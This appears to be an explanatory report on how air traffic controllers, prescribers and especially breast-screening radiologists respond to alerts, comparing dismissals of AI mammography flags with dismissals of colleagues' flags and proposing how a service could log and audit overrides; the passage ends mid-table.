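Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar and alert data around 495 real alerts to experienced controllers. They expected to find a cry-wolf effect because investigators had partly blamed it for some aircraft collisions.

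About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers there failed to respond to more true alerts or responded later, as would be expected if they had learned to ignore the system. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covered 497 alerts at five facilities and reached the same conclusion.

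Controllers were watching the same traffic as the software and had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded, so they did not need alerts to notice most conflicts. The result is less reassuring for settings where people depend on an alert to notice a problem, because they have more to lose by ignoring it. Controllers also complied less with alerts about conflicts that were difficult to visualise, where an independent warning should be most useful. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect.

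Controllers who don't respond to an alert have not necessarily neglected it. According to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, controllers did not respond to most of the safety alerts examined, and many of the alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at centres handling aircraft between airports were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded. This is a reasonable way to measure nuisance alerts, but the figure cannot show that controllers were right to ignore alerts, because the controllers' behaviour helped determine which alerts counted as nuisances.

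### Overrides of medication alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as allergies, duplicate drugs and harmful drug interactions. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

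The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%. Some of that variation must come from differences in how reviewers judged overrides, but it also means that an override rate of about 80% is compatible with very good or very bad decisions. Reviewers usually have nothing like a later cancer diagnosis to show whether an override was right. Only five of the 44 studies in the review looked at clinical outcomes, so "inappropriate" generally means that an expert disagreed with the prescriber, not that a patient was harmed.

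At one large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* traces many false alarms to software that looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored details about the patient, such as heart-rhythm measurements. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced almost half the alerts. The pharmacists' reviews are an imperfect standard because they might let a questionable prescription pass, but they give little support to the idea that most of these overrides were mistakes.

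At a 793-bed hospital, the share of medication alert overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Over three years, prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of overrides across all the medication alerts studied were appropriate. The figure was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts. But when the software suggested a different drug because of a patient's kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate. For suggestions based on age, 26.4% were.

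These differences are consistent with doctors getting used to dismissing poor alerts and then dismissing good ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this process, in which overriding becomes automatic and clinicians overlook alerts that could prevent harm. However, doctors might also have overridden the kidney alerts because they disagreed with the suggested drug or did not understand the warning. To identify a cry-wolf effect, researchers would need to compare how doctors who had seen different numbers of false alerts responded to the same kidney alerts.

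Overriding fewer alerts does not necessarily make the remaining overrides more appropriate. Primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals had screened out unimportant interaction alerts, and their prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, about twice the rate implied by the pooled estimate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides were appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. It may not represent other prescribers. Some of the 158 inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure or heart damage.

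The override rate also depends on how hard the software makes it to proceed past an alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 0.99% of prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 96.9% of those that triggered a mandatory alert. The levels also covered different problems, so the force of the alert cannot explain the whole difference. If every prescription that was not intercepted counts as an override, the rate across all three levels was 67%. Switching off the reminders would have cut that rate to 44% without changing any prescriber's decision.

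## Disagreement with an AI compared with disagreement between people

Radiologists dismiss most flags raised by only one colleague, so a high dismissal rate for AI alerts does not by itself show prejudice against machines. Prejudice would mean treating an AI system's flag differently from a colleague's when both are equally likely to be right. Two studies seem to show this, though both results have other possible explanations. In a Swedish trial, women flagged only by the AI system were recalled after consensus discussion much less often than women flagged only by a radiologist. In a French experiment, every correct mark that second readers dismissed came from AI.

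### How often panels dismiss a colleague's flag

In the Irish screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman, three to five radiologists, some of whom may have already read the mammogram, discuss the case at a regular meeting. Nuala Healy and her colleagues reviewed five years of these meetings at a Dublin centre, covering more than 2,500 women, according to Health Imaging. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* reports that the panel dismissed the flag in 60% of cases and recalled the woman in the other 40%.

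The panel probably found about four cancers for every 100 flags it discussed. This assumes that the 108 cancers AuntMinnie reports "among all patients" were only those in women the panel recalled. A total of 108 would be far too low for 187,333 screens, but it is believable for the recalled women, who accounted for 9.4% of all cancers diagnosed, according to AuntMinnie. Eight interval cancers followed the panel's discussions, though the true number may be higher because the centre's records of interval cancers were poor.

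*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) gives a much better count of the cancers that panels dismiss. This Norwegian study followed 487,118 women for two years. Two radiologists each scored the mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either sent the case to a consensus panel. The radiologists disagreed about 35,818 women, and the panels dismissed 75.4% of these cases.

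Of the 27,008 women whose flags were dismissed in this way, 340 (1.3%) had cancer within two years. After discussion, the radiologists recalled the other 8,810 women, and 697 of them had cancer. Norwegian radiologists therefore dismissed about a third of the correct flags that only one colleague had raised (340 of 1,037). This fraction excludes cancers found later in women they recalled and then cleared.

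Some of the 340 flags may have been correct only by luck, because the study matched flags to women and not to tumours. In an earlier Norwegian review of interval cancers in women who had been recalled and cleared, 42.9% of the women had been recalled for the same finding that later proved to be cancer. Some flags in the London study may also have been correct only by luck, because the AI system had often marked the wrong place.

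Dismissal rates also depend on how readily readers raise a flag. In Norway a score of 2 means "probably benign", while in Ireland a flag means the radiologist wants the woman recalled. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011), an English audit, covered 5,635 disagreements that a third reader settled. The programme in the southern Netherlands instead recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. *Characteristics of screen-detected cancers following concordant or discordant recalls* (Coolen, Lameijer and colleagues) reported the results for 99,013 mammograms.

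| Service | Women flagged by one of two readers | Flags dismissed | PPV of recall | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | about 2,500 | 60% | about 11% | about 4 |
| Norway | 35,818 | 75% | 7.9% | 1.9 |
| Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire | 5,635 | 73% | 8.4% | 2.3 |
| Southern Netherlands | 997 | none | 10.0% | 10.0 |

Dutch readers disagreed about only 1% of women, compared with 7.4% in Norway, so the cases they flagged probably looked more suspicious to begin with. The Dutch figure of ten cancers per 100 flags therefore does not mean that the other services dismissed most of their cancers. In an earlier Dutch study where a panel did settle disagreements, *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) calculated that referring every disputed case would have raised detection at repeat screens only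 from 4.4 to 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women.

Flags from two groups of human readers can also differ in how often they are correct. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the same 99,013 Dutch mammograms, the second reader alone flagged 612 women, of whom 82 (13.4%) had cancer. That leaves about 18 cancers (5%) among the 385 women whom only the first reader flagged. Neither reader could see the other's opinion, and the published results do not explain the gap. In a Scottish study of 83,265 mammograms, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, readers' opinions also varied with whether they read first or second, but second readers could choose to see the first reader's opinion.

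### Flags from radiologists and AI in Stockholm

The largest direct comparison comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial in which two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared what happened to flags from each combination of readers. The last column of this table is the number of cancers they reported divided by the number of women flagged.

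| Who flagged the woman | Women flagged | Recalled | PPV of recall | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% (19 of 86) | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% (9 of 263) | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% (9 of 360) | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% (61 of 244) | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% (137 of 400) | 28.3 |

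Women flagged by one radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled after the discussion as women flagged only by AI, yet the women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The team saw this as a sign that radiologists rely less on AI than on a colleague, and warned that this could hide some of AI's benefit. But according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they also acknowledged that the signs AI picks up may be less obvious to a radiologist.

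The two kinds of flag differ much less in cancers found per flag. For AI flags, a recall rate of 4.6% and a PPV of 22% give about 1.0 cancer per 100 flags. For flags from one radiologist, a recall rate of 14.2% and a PPV of 3.4% give about 0.5 per 100. These rates are based on 19 and 9 cancers, respectively, so the twofold difference could be due to chance.

The gap in the number of cancers found is smaller still for invasive cancers. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives PPVs of 13% after an AI flag and 3.07% after a flag from one radiologist, which is about 11 women and 8 women with invasive cancer. Some of the cancers that only AI flagged were nevertheless serious. One, a 9 mm invasive tumour in a 55-year-old woman, had already spread to a lymph node.

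The low PPV after a radiologist's flag is also weak evidence about radiologists in general, because the group "one radiologist only" excludes every woman whom the AI system flagged, and the system flagged 217 of the 235 women in whom the trial found cancer. In a programme without AI, the women flagged by one radiologist and the AI system would also have counted as one-reader flags. Including them brings the total to 2,490 flags, of which 80% were dismissed in discussion, with 2.8 cancers found per 100 flags. These figures are close to those from Norway and Coventry.

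The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for women flagged by exactly two of the three readers. When both were radiologists, 57.2% of the women were recalled after discussion, and 1.4 cancers were found per 100 flags. When they were the AI system and one radiologist, only 38.6% were recalled, but 9.7 cancers were found per 100 flags. The women flagged by the AI system and a radiologist were clearly more likely to have cancer. For those flagged by two radiologists to match them, about 52 of the 269 who were not recalled (19%) would need to have had cancer, but only 2.5% of those who were recalled did.

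### What the predictive values cannot show

A high PPV among recalled women does not show that many of the dismissed women had cancer, because the PPV is an average for only the women the panel recalled. A panel can apply the same standard to everyone and still produce very different averages.

Suppose a panel recalls any woman whose chance of cancer is above 2%. An AI system flags 1,900 women, of whom 90 have a suspicious lump and a 22% chance of cancer, and the rest have a 0.5% chance. Radiologists flag a different 1,900 women, of whom 260 have a 3.5% chance and the rest have a 0.5% chance. The panel recalls 90 women from the AI group, with a PPV of 22%, and 260 from the radiologists' group, with a PPV of 3.5%. These results look much like Stockholm's, even though the panel applied the same threshold to both groups and the women it dismissed had a 0.5% chance of cancer in each.

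If 400 of the 1,810 women dismissed from the AI group each had a 5% chance of cancer, the panel would have rejected AI flags that it would have accepted from a colleague. But the number of recalls and the PPVs would not change.

Following up the dismissed women could distinguish these possibilities. The Stockholm panel dismissed 1,800 women whom only AI had flagged. If more than about 61 of them (3.4%) had a cancer that a recall would have found, their average risk was higher than that of the women recalled after a flag from only one radiologist. That would be hard to explain unless the panel applied a stricter standard to AI. For the 388 women dismissed after flags from AI and one radiologist, the equivalent number is about 10, because 2.5% of the women recalled after flags from two radiologists had cancer.

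It is unclear from other studies which side of these limits Stockholm is on. If cancer was as common among the 1,800 women as among those dismissed in Norway, about 23 of them had it. If it was as common as among women whose AI alerts the London arbitrators overruled, about 70 had it, although London's follow-up was longer and included many cancers that a recall might not have found. A count below the limit would not prove equal treatment, so researchers could also group the dismissed cases by AI score to look for women at higher risk.

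Dembrower's team planned to analyse interval cancers once enough time had passed, according to AuntMinnie. The team appears not to have published that analysis by October 2026, more than four years after the last women joined the trial. As in Aberdeen, interval cancers alone would give an incomplete count, since in Norway they made up only 97 of the 340 cancers that followed a dismissed one-reader flag.

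A German study suggests that the PPV of recall depends heavily on how selective the panel is. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added different software to the usual two readers for 15,356 women in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Their totals imply that AI alone flagged 861 women. The consensus conference recalled 149 of them (17%), nearly four times Stockholm's share, and 10 of those recalled had cancer. The PPV was 6.7%, less than a third of Stockholm's, but the conference found 1.2 cancers per 100 flags, about the same as in Stockholm.

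The Aberdeen panel, which recalled 4% of the women whom only AI had flagged, found 0.8 cancers per 100 flags. The three services used different software and thresholds, and each found fewer than 20 cancers this way, so the true yields may be less similar than they look. Still, the German result gives little reason to think that Stockholm's panel would have found several times as many cancers if it had recalled four times as many women.

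### Hiding the first reader's identity in Strasbourg

In live screening, AI and radiologists flag different women, so nobody can tell whether a panel is responding to the source of a flag or to what the image shows. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* by assigning the source at random. Their Strasbourg experiment used past mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI system, Breast-SlimView, each acted as first reader and marked anything suspicious.

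Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers. For each case, the study randomized whether they saw marks from the AI system or from one of the five radiologists, and whether they were told the source. All marks appeared as the same kind of box. The second readers could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. They had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and they had read a page about the AI system's accuracy and typical mistakes.

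The AI system made more mistakes than the human first readers. The team had set its threshold to match the human readers' sensitivity, but its specificity was 71.5%, compared with their average of 84.5%. Many of its false alarms remained after the second reading, so the final decision was correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

However, second readers seemed to handle the AI system's mistakes better than human ones. In an analysis that adjusted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. The odds ratio is 2.14 (confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15) in the paper's results table and about 2.05 in its abstract. The abstract describes this result as a greater tendency to overturn wrong AI readings, but the ratio also covers decisions that followed correct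 readings.

This does not necessarily mean that second readers examined AI marks more critically, because some of the AI system's mistakes were easy to spot. Its false alarms included patches of normal tissue and large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false marks on these deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. The analysis accounted for whether a first reading was wrong but not for how obvious the mistake was, so a radiologist who had made the same mistakes might have been overruled just as often.

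Second readers seemed to correct more errors when they were told who had made the marks. Sossavi and colleagues report a "correction rate" of 19.1% when second readers knew the first reader's identity and 13.6% when they did not. They define this rate as the share of cases in which the second reader corrected a first reader's error. The percentages and the accompanying statistical test fit 84 and 60 corrections among 440 readings in each group, including readings in which the first reader had made no error, so the rates do not imply that more than 80% of errors went uncorrected.

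The paper's full table of outcomes shows that second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors, or 48%. They dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of 52 missed cancers. Neither 19.1% nor 13.6% measures how likely a second reader was to correct an error, but the comparison between them can still be fair, since random assignment should have spread the errors about evenly.

Second readers also dismissed 13 of the 316 correct flags, and all 13 came from the AI system. The AI system and the radiologists were about equally sensitive and each read first about half the time, so roughly 158 of the correct flags must have been the AI system's. Second readers dismissed about 8% of those and none of the radiologists'. If the source had made no difference and each dismissal were independent, the chance of all 13 falling on the AI system's flags would be about 1 in 8,000. But several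 second readers could reject the same AI mark, and one woman could have cancer in both breasts, so the dismissals were not fully independent and may come from only a handful of women.

Final sensitivity was 85.2% after AI readings and 90.7% after human readings, and the dismissals are enough to account for the difference.

Open distrust of AI probably does not explain most of the dismissals. Second readers knew that the flag came from AI in seven of the 13 cases but not in the other six. If the AI label had put them off, they should have dismissed many more flags when they could see it. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, and some readers may have guessed the source. Two of the four readers had used the software before, and scattered boxes on harmless calcium deposits could have shown them that the flags came from AI.

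A better explanation is that most of the marked cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that badly sized boxes and the number of false alarms may also have contributed. In one of their examples, the AI system correctly marked a cancer in the right breast and wrongly marked something in the left, and the second reader rejected the mark on the cancer.

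### Different mistakes

A colleague who flags a cancer has recognised it by eye, so another radiologist has a good chance of recognising it too. An AI system may flag cancers that radiologists in general find hard to see. The people judging its alerts would then have the same difficulty seeing the cancer as the reader who missed it, and could dismiss a correct alert even after looking carefully.

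Invasive lobular cancers, which often spread through breast tissue without forming a distinct lump, are a likely example. In the German study, the AI system flagged 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist would have flagged 7. In Strasbourg, 6 of the 15 cancers missed by at least one human first reader were lobular, as were 2 of the 8 missed by AI. Four of the 15 appeared as asymmetries or areas of increased density, but none of the 8 did.

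The AI system missed 13 of the 115 cancers in the German study, including four of a fast-growing type called triple-negative. By contrast, all nine invasive cancers that only AI found had features of a slow-growing type. Lehnen and colleagues point out that this raises the possibility of overdiagnosis, or finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. If so, panels lose less by dismissing some correct AI alerts than by dismissing the same number of correct flags from colleagues.

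People also miss cancers that are neither faint nor small. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, asked 14 radiologists to examine 26 cancers on which an AI system and earlier human readers had disagreed. The AI system had missed 15 and the human readers 11. The cancers that people missed were larger, with a median size of 21 mm compared with 9 mm for those the AI missed. The radiologists judged cancer "very likely" in 32.5% of their readings of the cancers people missed, compared with 19.5% for those the AI missed, but with so few cases this difference could easily be due to chance.

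These results are consistent with both explanations of a dismissed alert. In about two-thirds of readings, the radiologists did not think a cancer missed by people was very likely to be cancer, even when looking at it again. In the other third they did, so an alert that made someone look again might well have led to a recall. The 14 radiologists also agreed poorly with one another, which suggests that whether such an alert leads to a recall depends partly on who judges it.

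Agreement between an AI system and a person is strong evidence because they make different mistakes. Two radiologists who learned to read mammograms in similar ways may be misled by the same harmless shadow, which is less likely to mislead both a radiologist and an AI system. This would explain why, in Stockholm, a flag from AI and one radiologist led to a cancer diagnosis about seven times as often as a flag from two radiologists without AI. Panels that give more weight to agreement between two colleagues than to agreement between a colleague and the AI are mistaken, at least for that system.

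### Reasons, earlier images and responsibility

A colleague can also explain why they flagged a case. In Norway, two radiologists who disagree try to settle the case together and consult a third if they cannot. The one who flagged it can point to a distortion, describe how it has changed since the last visit and answer objections. The London arbitrators had only a box from the AI system. Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators may have overruled some correct alerts because they could not see why the system had raised them.

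A radiologist's ability to argue for a flag helps only if the better argument tends to win, because a confident colleague can also persuade a panel to recall a healthy woman. In the Stockholm trial, the panel recalled 360 women after both radiologists had flagged them, and 351 of these women did not have cancer. Reluctance to contradict two colleagues might account for some of those recalls, but the trial did not record how the panel reached its decisions.

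Earlier mammograms give a panel a more solid reason to treat an AI's flag differently from a colleague's. The systems used in London and Aberdeen did not analyse earlier mammograms, but a colleague who flags an area has probably already taken them into account. The fact that an area has not changed since then is therefore a weaker reason to overrule a colleague than to overrule one of these systems.

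Experiments can remove all these differences by giving the same advice under different labels. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of which was wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, while physicians with less experience reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate under either label.

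What radiologists say about AI advice is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them. This fits the Strasbourg result, in which second readers dismissed correct AI flags about equally often with and without the label. For the same reason, the London arbitrators' dissatisfaction with the AI system does not show that they would have accepted the same boxes from a colleague.

Concerns about responsibility could instead make radiologists more likely to accept AI alerts. Unlike a colleague who raises a flag, an AI system can't share responsibility for the case, and its alert leaves a record that the radiologist was warned. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants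 were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if it had also missed it.

Some radiologists in the aneurysm experiment worried about such lawsuits. If this fear were the main influence on panels, the Stockholm panels should have recalled more women on the basis of an AI flag alone, not fewer. Consensus discussion may have weakened the fear by spreading the blame for a missed cancer among several people. A radiologist working alone cannot share the blame, and may find it harder to dismiss the same alert.

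## Measuring overrides from routine records

The Stockholm trial recorded every flag and every recall, but the outcomes of the dismissed flags are missing, so nobody can tell whether its panel gave the AI system's flags too little weight. A screening service that wants to know how its own experts handle alerts will have the same problem unless it logs each decision when the expert makes it and then matches the log to cancers diagnosed over the following years.

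### What to record

Each alert needs its own entry in the log, with at least the following:

| Item | Why the service needs it |
|---|---|
| The expert's judgement before the alert | To tell whether the alert changed anything |
| The alert, its score and the position of every mark | To separate the right woman from the right place |
| What the expert saw on the screen | To exclude alerts that nobody saw |
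| The software versions and the operating point | To avoid mixing alerts that are not comparable |
| The final decision, with the position of any area recalled | To check whether the recall was for the marked area |
| Who decided | To distinguish people reviewing their own reading from people reviewing a colleague's |
| The reason for an override | To learn what the expert thought before anyone knew the outcome |
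| The time taken | To find alerts that the expert barely looked at |

Experts do not see every alert that the system raises. In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues counted triggered, displayed and accepted alerts separately. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, but only 27% of those the software triggered. A service that logged triggered alerts but not displayed ones would greatly overestimate how often its radiologists dismissed the alerts they saw.

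A service can easily log a reader's initial judgement when the alert comes after it, as in Germany. If alerts are on the screen from the start, the service has to ask readers to enter a judgement before seeing them, which changes how they work.

The location of a suspicious finding is easily lost from routine records. Warren and colleagues had paperwork for 954 women that gave a human reader's opinion but not the location that had concerned the reader. In Germany, annotations made in one viewer did not display reliably in another, which is one reason some radiologists read cases outside the AI software when they expected them to go to the consensus conference. A log kept only by the AI software would omit those readings, which would include many of the more suspicious cases.

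The median is a better guide to a typical reading time than the mean, because a few very long readings, perhaps including interruptions, can pull up the mean. Examinations that the German software tagged as normal took a median of 16 seconds to read but a mean of 39 seconds.

A service can test its log before any expert sees an alert. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) describe how a Birmingham service ran Mia, the system used in Aberdeen, silently for eight months alongside its usual double reading. They recorded whether it was the woman's first screen, her age and breast density, the type, size and site of any abnormality, the make of the mammography machine and the pathology results. A silent trial can't measure overrides, but a service can use it to estimate how many alerts to expect and to find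 which fields staff fail to fill in.

### Three rates from one audit

In a hypothetical audit, a service reviews 1,000 AI-only alerts, meaning alerts on women whom no human reader had flagged. By the end of follow-up, 40 of the women have been diagnosed with cancer.

| | Expert accepted the alert | Expert dismissed the alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (correct alert) | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| No cancer (wrong alert) | 90 | 870 | 960 |
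| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

Three rates describe what the experts did:

Correct-alert dismissal rate = correct alerts dismissed / all correct alerts = 24/40 = 60%

Wrong-alert acceptance rate = wrong alerts acted on / all wrong alerts = 90/960 = 9.4%

Override error rate = correct alerts dismissed / all alerts dismissed = 24/894 = 2.7%

The dismissal rate and the override error rate count the same 24 women but give different impressions. The experts dismissed most of the cancers that the system had flagged, but were right about 97% of the alerts they dismissed. The contrast was smaller in London, where the dismissal rate was 21% and the override error rate was 3.9%. A service should publish both rates, because someone defending the experts will want to quote the override error rate and someone selling the software will prefer the dismissal rate.

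The override error rate also depends heavily on what share of the alerts are correct. If the same experts dismissed 60% of correct alerts and accepted 9.4% of wrong ones in a set where half the alerts were correct, about 40% of their overrides would be errors, even though their behaviour had not changed. The override error rate is therefore a poor way to compare services whose systems have different operating points.

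### Why the override rate and overall agreement are not enough

The experts in the audit overrode 894 of 1,000 alerts, an override rate of 89.4%. That rate would have been the same whether the 106 alerts they accepted included all 40 cancers (a correct-alert dismissal rate of zero) or none of them (a rate of 100%).

Overall agreement between the experts and the system is even less informative. Suppose the service screened 20,000 women and these 894 overrides were the only disagreements. Agreement would be 95.5%, mostly because the experts and the system both called nearly every healthy woman normal. Cancers that both missed would also count as agreement.

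A disagreement between software and a radiologist may not mean that the radiologist missed anything important. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software disagreed with 5,289 of 25,104 radiologists' reports (21.1%). A radiologist supplied by the software's vendor reviewed the disagreements and identified important missed findings in 47. The hospitals' radiologists agreed about 35 of them, or 0.1% of all the X-rays. Nobody reviewed the reports the software agreed with, so the study could not count findings that both had missed.

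An override rate also can't show which overrides put patients at risk. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of prescribing alerts, patients were more likely to be harmed by a drug after overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate than after those judged appropriate. This is some reason to trust the reviewers' judgements, but reviewers who already knew about the harm may have been more willing to call an override inappropriate.

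### How much 40 cancers can show

With only 40 correct alerts, the 60% dismissal rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The service can be fairly sure that its experts dismiss a large share of correct alerts, but it can't estimate that share precisely. The wrong-alert acceptance rate has a much narrower interval, 7.7% to 11.4%, because it is based on 960 women.

A smaller service would get a less precise estimate. If it had 10 correct alerts and dismissed 6, the confidence interval would run from 31% to 83%. A service would need about 370 correct alerts to measure a rate near 60% to within five percentage points. If 4% of all alerts are correct, that means more than 9,000 alerts. Most services would have to combine their data or wait many years.

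Comparing services is harder still. Suppose a second service also has 40 correct alerts and dismisses 18 of them, or 45%. Even this difference of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance, because its interval runs from about 7 points in the other direction to 37 points.

Ranking individual readers would be misleading. If ten readers each judged four of the 40 correct alerts, and all ten had the same underlying dismissal rate of 60%, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of them dismissed all four. A manager looking for a reader who ignores the AI would therefore probably single someone out, even if no reader was more likely than the others to dismiss an alert.

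### The right woman or the right place

The audit so far has used case-level scoring, which counts an alert as correct if the woman had cancer. Location-level scoring also requires the system to have marked the cancer itself. Suppose the system had marked the right place for 15 of the 16 cancers whose alerts the experts accepted, but for only 14 of the 24 whose alerts they dismissed. The experts would then have dismissed 14 of 29 correct alerts (48%), rather than 24 of 40 (60%).

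The other 11 alerts now count as wrong. The experts accepted one of these, so the wrong-alert acceptance rate is now 91 of 971, still 9.4%. The override error rate falls from 2.7% to 1.6%. Location affects the dismissal rate most because that rate has a small denominator.

The scoring method also affects how well the system appears to perform. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital explains in RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* that case-level scoring gives an AI system credit for any positive examination, even if its mark is unrelated to the cancer. Her team counted only correctly located marks and credited the software with 73 of 224 interval cancers (32.6%). In London, the AI system's sensitivity for interval cancers was 27% by case and 16% by location, and for next-round cancers it was 29% and 15%.

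A service therefore has to decide in advance how close a mark must be to count as a hit. For the areas that arbitrators marked for recall, Warren and colleagues used intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They counted a value of at least 0.1 as a hit, and a radiologist checked every overlap below 0.3. This lenient rule is sensible because even a loosely drawn box around a tumour shows the next person where to look.

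Case-level scoring suits a service that wants to know which women might have benefited from a recall, because further tests can find a tumour that the software failed to mark. Location-level scoring is fairer for judging whether an expert should have believed the alert.

### Waiting for the dismissed cases

An expert who accepts an alert usually learns within weeks whether it was correct, but if the expert dismisses it, nobody tests the woman, and the expert learns the answer years later, if ever. Researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, and so learn little about cancers in the men below it. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points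 out that testing everyone would often be impractical or unethical, since the definitive test may be invasive or expensive.

In the invented audit, verification bias would at first make it look as if the experts had dismissed no cancers. Soon after the screening round, the service knows of only the 16 cancers whose alerts the experts accepted, so the dismissal rate is 0 of 16. Suppose that 9 of the 24 dismissed cancers are found between screens and the other 15 at the next visit. The rate rises to 9 of 25, or 36%, when the interval cancers are counted, and doesn't reach 24 of 40, or 60%, until after the next round.

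The wrong-alert acceptance rate can be estimated without waiting for follow-up. The service soon knows that 90 of the accepted alerts were wrong. If it assumes that all 894 dismissed alerts were wrong too, the rate is 90 out of 984, or 9.1%, compared with the final 9.4%. A service can therefore report within months how often its experts accept false alarms, but it should leave the dismissal rate blank until follow-up is complete.

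Ending follow-up early can leave out a large share of the cancers. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) gives NHS programme rates for 1997 to 2003 of 5.5 interval cancers per 10,000 screens in the first year after screening, 11.3 in the second and 12.2 in the third. A service that stopped counting after two years would have missed about 42% of the interval cancers, as well as all the cancers found at the next screen. Counts also depend on how well a cancer registry records diagnoses, and on whether a service includes ductal carcinoma in situ and women who have stopped attending.

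Even with complete follow-up, accepted alerts are checked by biopsy, while dismissed alerts are checked only by whether a cancer is found later. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification. A slow-growing cancer counts as a correct alert if the expert accepted the alert, but may never appear in the records if the expert dismissed it, so the measured rate at which experts dismiss correct alerts is too low. A cancer that began after the screen has the opposite effect, because it makes a rightly dismissed false alarm look like a correct alert.

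English services could build on their existing reviews of interval cancers. *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, the official guidance, describes annual local reviews led by the director of breast screening. If the director's team had the override log, they could check each cancer against it. They would also need to include cancers found at the next screen in the review.

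### Cancers that nobody could have seen

Houssami and Hunter conclude that most interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, and that readers missed about 20–25%. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* gives a figure of about 20%, and adds that the signs of these missed cancers were usually hard to see without hindsight.

AI systems sometimes flag women whose cancers were invisible on the mammogram. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* tested Mia on past mammograms from the Aberdeen service, whose readers had met to agree on how visible each interval cancer was.

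| Visibility on the screening mammogram | Interval cancers | Flagged by the AI system |
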